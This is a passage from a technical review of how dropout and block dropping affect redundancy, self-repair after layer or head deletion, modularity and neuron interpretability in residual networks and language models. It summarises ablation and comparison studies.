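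Unit dropout before the classifier encourages a network to rely on a variety of features, but not to compute each one at several depths. In a residual network, the vector before the classifier is the sum of contributions from all the blocks. Dropping one of its entries removes part of every block's contribution at once, so computing a feature at several depths doesn't protect it. To test whether diversity across depth has any benefit of its own, one could fine-tune the same pretrained network with heavy unit dropout in one run and heavy block dropping in another, then compare the two on shifted data.

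Li claims better results under distribution shift from a different kind of perturbation, which is learned separately for each class and applied at one selected layer. Because the perturbation is learned and affects only that layer, even a clear improvement would not be evidence for dropping blocks at random.

### What tolerance implies about the location of features

A network can learn to tolerate missing blocks in several ways. It can store the same information in more than one block, which is the outcome that would discourage single-layer features. Its later blocks can learn to handle altered input, as the image decoder trained with FuseReg probably did. Or it can do most of its computation in blocks that training rarely drops, so that the others contribute little. In the last case, removing a late block does little harm because the block was contributing little, and the network may depend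 on its early blocks more than before.

Test error and perplexity cannot distinguish between these outcomes. Even the success of shortened networks is ambiguous, because removing alternate layers works both when neighbouring layers hold copies of the same information and when each layer makes only a small refinement. Researchers could train two networks that differ only in block dropping, fit the same kind of crosscoder to each, and compare how many layers each crosscoder's latents draw on.

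An experiment by Liu and colleagues comes closer to the question, though it concerns ordinary dropout. They edited facts stored in BERT models, for example by making a model complete a statement with a different name. One editing method, MEND, learns to convert training gradients into small changes to the weights. After enough pretraining, it succeeded significantly more often in models trained without dropout. Another method, ReFT, changes activations instead of weights and worked equally well in models trained with and without dropout.

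Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout makes a network store several independent copies of a fact, which would protect the network but mean that an edit has to change every copy. But models trained without dropout were better language models in general, and that alone might make them easier to edit. Any copies could also be in the same layer, because ordinary dropout removes single units. Liu and colleagues did not look for copies with activation probes, which they consider too dependent on the input to show where a network stores a fact.

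## Lesion and comparison studies: redundancy and ease of interpretation

If dropout makes a network store several copies of a fact, as Liu and colleagues suggest, it may also change how easy the network is to interpret. Researchers have studied this by deleting parts of trained networks and by comparing networks trained with and without dropout. The deletion studies show that networks tolerate missing layers, and partly compensate for them, even when trained without dropout. The comparisons suggest that dropout makes small networks more modular and their activations more redundant, but these comparisons mostly concern single units, not layers.

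### Two opposed expectations

Some researchers have argued informally that dropout should make networks easier to interpret. A feature that exists only in the correlations among many units fails when any one of them is missing. Dropout should therefore favour units that are useful individually, which researchers could study one at a time.

*Polysemantic Dropout* (2025) describes the opposite expectation, drawing on Marshall and Kirchner's coding-theory argument. On this view, dropout spreads each feature over many neurons, which discourages codes in which each neuron has one meaning. A researcher looking at a single neuron would then see fragments of several features.

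Redundancy can involve plain copies or mixtures. Both make deletion experiments harder to interpret, but only mixtures make single units harder to interpret, so the two expectations conflict less than they seem to.

### Deleting blocks of residual networks

In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) deleted blocks from trained image classifiers. Their main network had 110 layers in 54 residual blocks and was trained on CIFAR-10 without stochastic depth. They compared it with a 15-layer VGG network, which has no residual connections. Deleting any single layer reduced the VGG network's accuracy to chance. Deleting a residual block made no noticeable difference unless it was one of the few that reduce the image's resolution, and even then the effect was modest. A 200-layer residual network trained on ImageNet behaved similarly.

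Larger deletions did more damage. With ten random blocks missing, the error roughly tripled, from about 6% to around 20%, though Veit and colleagues call this loss slight. With 20 missing, performance fell severely. Swapping the positions of randomly chosen blocks also raised the error smoothly.

They explain this tolerance by the many paths through or around the blocks. Short paths are more likely than long ones to survive a deletion. If $d$ of $n$ blocks are missing, the share of paths through $x$ blocks that remains is

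$$\binom{n-d}{x}\Big/\binom{n}{x}.$$

Removing ten of the 54 blocks leaves about 10% of the paths that pass through ten blocks, but only 0.04% of those that pass through 27. Short paths also matter more in training. Veit and colleagues found that almost all of the gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, which make up only 0.45% of all paths. They then trained a new network with 23 randomly chosen blocks active in each step, dropping more blocks than the stochastic depth network described earlier. Its error was 5.96%, not significantly different from the 6.10% of the network trained with all blocks active.

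Veit and colleagues also repeated the single deletions on a network trained with stochastic depth. It was only slightly more resilient than an ordinary residual network, apparently because it depended less on the blocks that reduce resolution. An ordinary residual network already performs almost as well with one block missing, so there was little room for improvement, and tolerance of a single deletion is not evidence that block dropping has made a network more redundant. The benefit of block dropping is easier to see when many layers are removed at once, as in the LayerDrop experiments.

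### Deleting and swapping layers of language models

Transformers also have residual connections, and they similarly tolerate the loss of a layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeats the single-layer deletions on a transformer and finds that only the first layer is crucial. Deleting any other layer barely increased perplexity.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested four GPT-2 and four Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers. They deleted each layer in turn and, in a separate experiment, swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. Without further training, the models generally kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy. Deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic, probably because all later layers depend on what it computes. In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less harm than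 deleting one, so neighbouring layers seem able to work in either order to some extent.

The GPT-2 models tolerated these changes better than the Pythia models. Lad and colleagues suspect this is partly because OpenAI trained GPT-2 with dropout, which may have increased redundancy. But GPT-2 models also have fewer parameters per layer. GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion parameters in 48 layers, while Pythia-1.4B has 1.4 billion in 24, so deleting one layer removes roughly half as much of GPT-2 XL. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot isolate the effect of dropout. The Pythia models that Liu and colleagues trained at different dropout rates would allow a cleaner test because they have the same architecture.

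### Self-repair without dropout

Later parts of a network can also respond to a deletion, which makes the deletion's effect harder to interpret. In GPT-2 small, backup heads take over when researchers delete the attention heads that normally supply a name. Wang and colleagues reported these backup heads in 2022 and suggested that dropout had caused the network to develop them.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter, 32-layer model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, trained without dropout or stochastic depth. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport a named person plays, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is the amount a layer's own output adds to the score of the model's highest-scoring next token. The total effect is the change in that score when the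 layer's output is replaced with its output on a different prompt and later layers are recomputed from the changed input.

For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should be at least as large because later layers also lose information they would have used. In one example, after McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more. Late MLPs, which often lower the score of the leading token, also lowered it less. At middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

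McGrath and colleagues' result shows that self-repair can develop without dropout. They say this disproves the dropout explanation, but dropout might still strengthen self-repair. Testing that would require two models that differ only in whether they were trained with dropout. They also speculate that training may occasionally break parts of a network by itself, which would favour networks that tolerate damage even without dropout, but they did not test this idea.

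*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended these findings from whole layers to single attention heads, and from factual prompts to ordinary text. Self-repair occurred in models of several families and sizes, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the head's original effect, and the model predicted the next token better without the head.

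### What a single deletion can miss

Rushing and Nanda illustrate self-repair with a hypothetical attention head that adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token. Deleting the head lowers the score by only 0.2, so self-repair is 0.3. The table shows how three mechanisms could produce roughly the same result.

| Mechanism | Before the deletion | After the deletion | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
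| A backup head takes over | Head adds 0.5, backup adds 0 | Backup adds 0.3 | 0.2 |
| A later part stops erasing | Head adds 0.5, later part subtracts 0.3 | Later part subtracts 0 | 0.2 |
| The network rescales what is left | Total score is 15, including 0.5 from the head | The remaining 14.5 grows by 2% to 14.79 | 0.21 |

Only the backup head is a case of redundancy. The deleted head normally does the whole job, so the measured fall of 0.2 understates its role. Ranking heads by the damage from single deletions would place it below a head that adds only 0.3 but has no backup.

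With erasure, it is less clear which figure is right, because the head writes 0.5 but the network keeps only 0.2 of it even when nothing has been removed. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons, which vary with the text, often do much of this erasing. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least a tenth of one head's effect in more than 40% of cases.

Rescaling happens because a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its length before making a prediction. Deleting a head often shortens the stream, and dividing by the smaller length makes everything left in it larger. Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate is that this compensates for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

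Rescaling also depends on what replaces the deleted output. Rushing and Nanda looked at the tokens on which one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect. The stream became shorter on 91% of these tokens when they substituted the head's output from another text, on 99% when they used its average output, and on all of them when they used zeros. Lad and colleagues zeroed the output of whole layers, so rescaling may explain some of the tolerance to deletion they found.

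Training with parts removed could strengthen any of these responses, or none. To show that it creates redundancy, researchers would need to find the backup parts, for example by deleting parts in pairs, and check whether a matched network trained with all its parts intact has fewer of them.

### Layers that undo each other

Intact networks also erase information, and differences between model families weakly suggest that dropout may reduce this. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what different layers add to the residual stream, averaged over about 100,000 tokens. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer's contribution tends to point partly against the previous layer's, especially in the first two-thirds of the network. The average cosine similarity is about −0.2, so if the two contributions are equally long, the second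 cancels about a fifth of the first. Layers further apart do not show this opposition.

The later layer responds directly to the earlier one. When Patrawala and colleagues doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer sometimes wrote in the same direction as the missing output, which resembles self-repair. The correction is also selective, with the next layer almost completely reversing some directions and reinforcing others. They suggest that a layer writes several candidate features and the next one removes those that do not fit the context, but they did not test this explanation.

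This matters for interpretation because a researcher who reads one layer may find features that the network is about to discard. The pattern is absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, and Patrawala and colleagues suggest that the dropout steps in both architectures may be the reason. The linear model gives this some support, since random removal penalises contributions that cancel the most heavily. If dropout discourages cancellation, a single layer's output would be a better guide to what the network keeps, in line with the more hopeful expectation.

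However, the evidence for this is weak. GPT-2 and Phi also differ from the other families in their data and design, and a dropout step has no effect if its rate is zero during training. A comparison of models that differ only in their dropout rate would be more informative. Patrawala and colleagues have already tracked the pattern through training in OLMo 7B, where it begins to appear about a fifth of the way through.

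### Reliance on single units

The evidence on how dropout affects reliance on single units is better. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, deleted increasing numbers of units from image classifiers. Networks trained on random labels, which they could learn only by memorising each image, lost accuracy after fewer deletions than networks trained on correct labels.

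Networks that tolerated deletions better also tended to generalise better when all the labels were correct. Among 200 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the five with the lowest generalisation error tolerated deletions better than the five with the highest. Across another 192 networks with varied training settings, the rank correlation between tolerance and test accuracy was 0.914. Learning the real structure of the data could produce both tolerance and accuracy, so this does not show that making a network more tolerant would improve its accuracy.

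Morcos and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits, with either correct or random labels, at dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Deleting up to the fraction of units dropped in training barely reduced accuracy on the training data for either kind of label. Beyond that fraction, accuracy fell quickly in the networks trained on random labels. It fell much less in those trained on correct labels, and by about the same amount at all three dropout rates.

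They explain this by noting that a memorising network can withstand dropout by storing each piece of information in several units, but gains nothing from more copies than training requires. At a dropout rate of 0.2, for example, a network with two copies loses both 4% of the time, and one with three copies loses all of them 0.8% of the time. Tolerance to removing units beyond the training rate therefore seems to depend on what the network has learned. This fits the LayerDrop results, in which networks also tolerated the removal of layers well beyond the training rate.

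A network that depends less on single units may also have units that are harder to interpret. Morcos and colleagues found that batch normalisation, which standardises each unit's activity during training, made networks more tolerant of deletions and their units less selective for particular classes. Highly selective units were not especially important to the network, and in the CIFAR-10 networks, more selective units tended to matter less, with a rank correlation of −0.428.

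*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) qualifies this conclusion by measuring the damage to each class separately. Deleting some units greatly harms a few classes but hardly changes overall accuracy. In a classifier with 1,000 equally common classes, for example, deleting a unit that only one class needs can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. A small effect on overall accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a unit is redundant. Individual units were also more specialised by class than random directions in the same activations, so they carry some meaning of their own.

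### Dropout and modularity

A network might be easier to interpret if its units fell into groups that researchers could study separately. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, used an algorithm to divide networks into 12 groups with strong internal connections and weak connections to other groups. They scored each division by its normalised cut:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{12}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}.$$

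Here $W(X_i,\bar X_i)$ is the total strength of the connections that leave group $X_i$, and $\text{vol}(X_i)$ is the total strength of all connections of its units, added up unit by unit. Lower scores mean a more modular network. Before training, the fully connected networks scored between 10.2 and 10.4, so on average about 86% of a group's connection strength led outside it.

Any uneven set of weights produces some grouping by chance, so Filan and colleagues also compared each trained network with 50 copies whose weights they had randomly shuffled within each layer.

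Filan and colleagues trained networks with four hidden layers on small images of digits and clothes, and found that a dropout rate of 0.5 made them more modular, both in absolute terms and relative to their shuffled versions. Dropout might have been expected to blur the groups, because it encourages each unit to draw on many others. An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), reports almost no overlap between the scores of networks trained with and without dropout.

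The results for convolutional networks were less clear. A VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 was usually no more modular than its shuffled versions. The exceptions used both dropout and pruning, which removes weak connections during training.

Redundancy might explain why dropout increases modularity. If several units hold copies of the same feature, they probably connect to the same later units, and the algorithm would tend to place them in one group. In that case, single units could become less important while groups became easier to separate.

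The groups partly reflect separate computations. Filan and colleagues trained some networks on images made of two digits side by side. The networks were more modular, relative to their shuffled versions, when they had to recognise and add two unrelated digits than when both digits belonged to the same class. But the score depends only on connection strength, so a low score does not show that people can understand what each group does.

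### Units that respond to several features

Marshall and Kirchner tested their coding argument by training image autoencoders with dropout rates of up to 80%. They measured redundancy by how unevenly the variance of a layer's activations is spread across directions. If the directions are ranked from highest variance to lowest, the variance of direction $k$ is roughly proportional to $k^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is negative. A more negative $\alpha$ means that the variance is concentrated in fewer directions. With 1,000 directions, for example, the top ten hold 39% of the variance if $\alpha$ is −1 and 94% if it is −2.

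Higher dropout rates generally produced a steeper decline, which indicates more redundancy. They also made it easier to recover information from a layer as a whole. Marshall and Kirchner showed the networks a moving dot and combined each layer's activations into a few random mixtures. At higher dropout rates, these mixtures explained more of the variation in the input. Dropout may therefore make whole layers easier to read but single units harder. However, a moving dot is far simpler than the features interpretability researchers look for in language models. The extra redundancy also reduces how much information a layer can hold, which might force features to share directions more often.

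Units can respond to several features for reasons unrelated to dropout. According to *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025), Lecomte and colleagues showed that a network's random initial weights can cause this even when it has enough units for every feature. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* also compares the most active 30% of GPT-2's neurons for the two classes of a film-review dataset, and finds that more than 60% of them are the same, compared with about 30% expected from random selection. OpenAI trained GPT-2 with dropout, but showing that dropout caused the overlap would require a matched model trained without it. Some overlap would occur anyway, because both classes consist of film reviews.

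*Beyond Interpretability* (2024) gives a reason to doubt that noise always favours sharing units between features. In a small artificial network, features that did not share directions withstood noisy inputs and wrong training labels better than features in superposition. However, the input noise was added only during testing, so the result does not show which arrangement a network would learn if trained with that noise. Dropout also differs from input noise because a feature stored in a single unit disappears completely when dropout removes that unit.

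### How far findings about units apply to layers

The findings of Morcos, Filan, and Marshall and Kirchner concern units or groups of units. They apply only partly to block dropping, because the copies that unit dropout encourages may all be in one layer. Greater redundancy under unit dropout is therefore not evidence that features have spread across depth.

Block dropping also puts no direct pressure on the units within a layer to be individually useful, because they all stay or disappear together. The optimistic argument for dropout would then apply to whole layers rather than individual units. Each layer's output might become easier to interpret on its own, while the computation inside the layer remained as hard to interpret as before.

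The modularity results are harder to extend to block dropping. In the networks of Filan and colleagues, units connect only to units in neighbouring layers, so any group with internal connections must span at least two layers. Dropout therefore strengthened these multi-layer groups, and skipping a whole layer would interrupt many of them at once. It is an open question whether block dropping would make the groups more or less distinct.

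Layer masking leaves the network unchanged, so it can affect only how readable the module's latents are, such as the semantic latents in masked crosscoders. Self-repair still matters to researchers who test those latents by changing the network's activations. If later layers compensate for the change, a latent that tracks something the network uses may appear to have little effect. A crosscoder that covers the compensating layers could help by showing which other latents become more active after the intervention.
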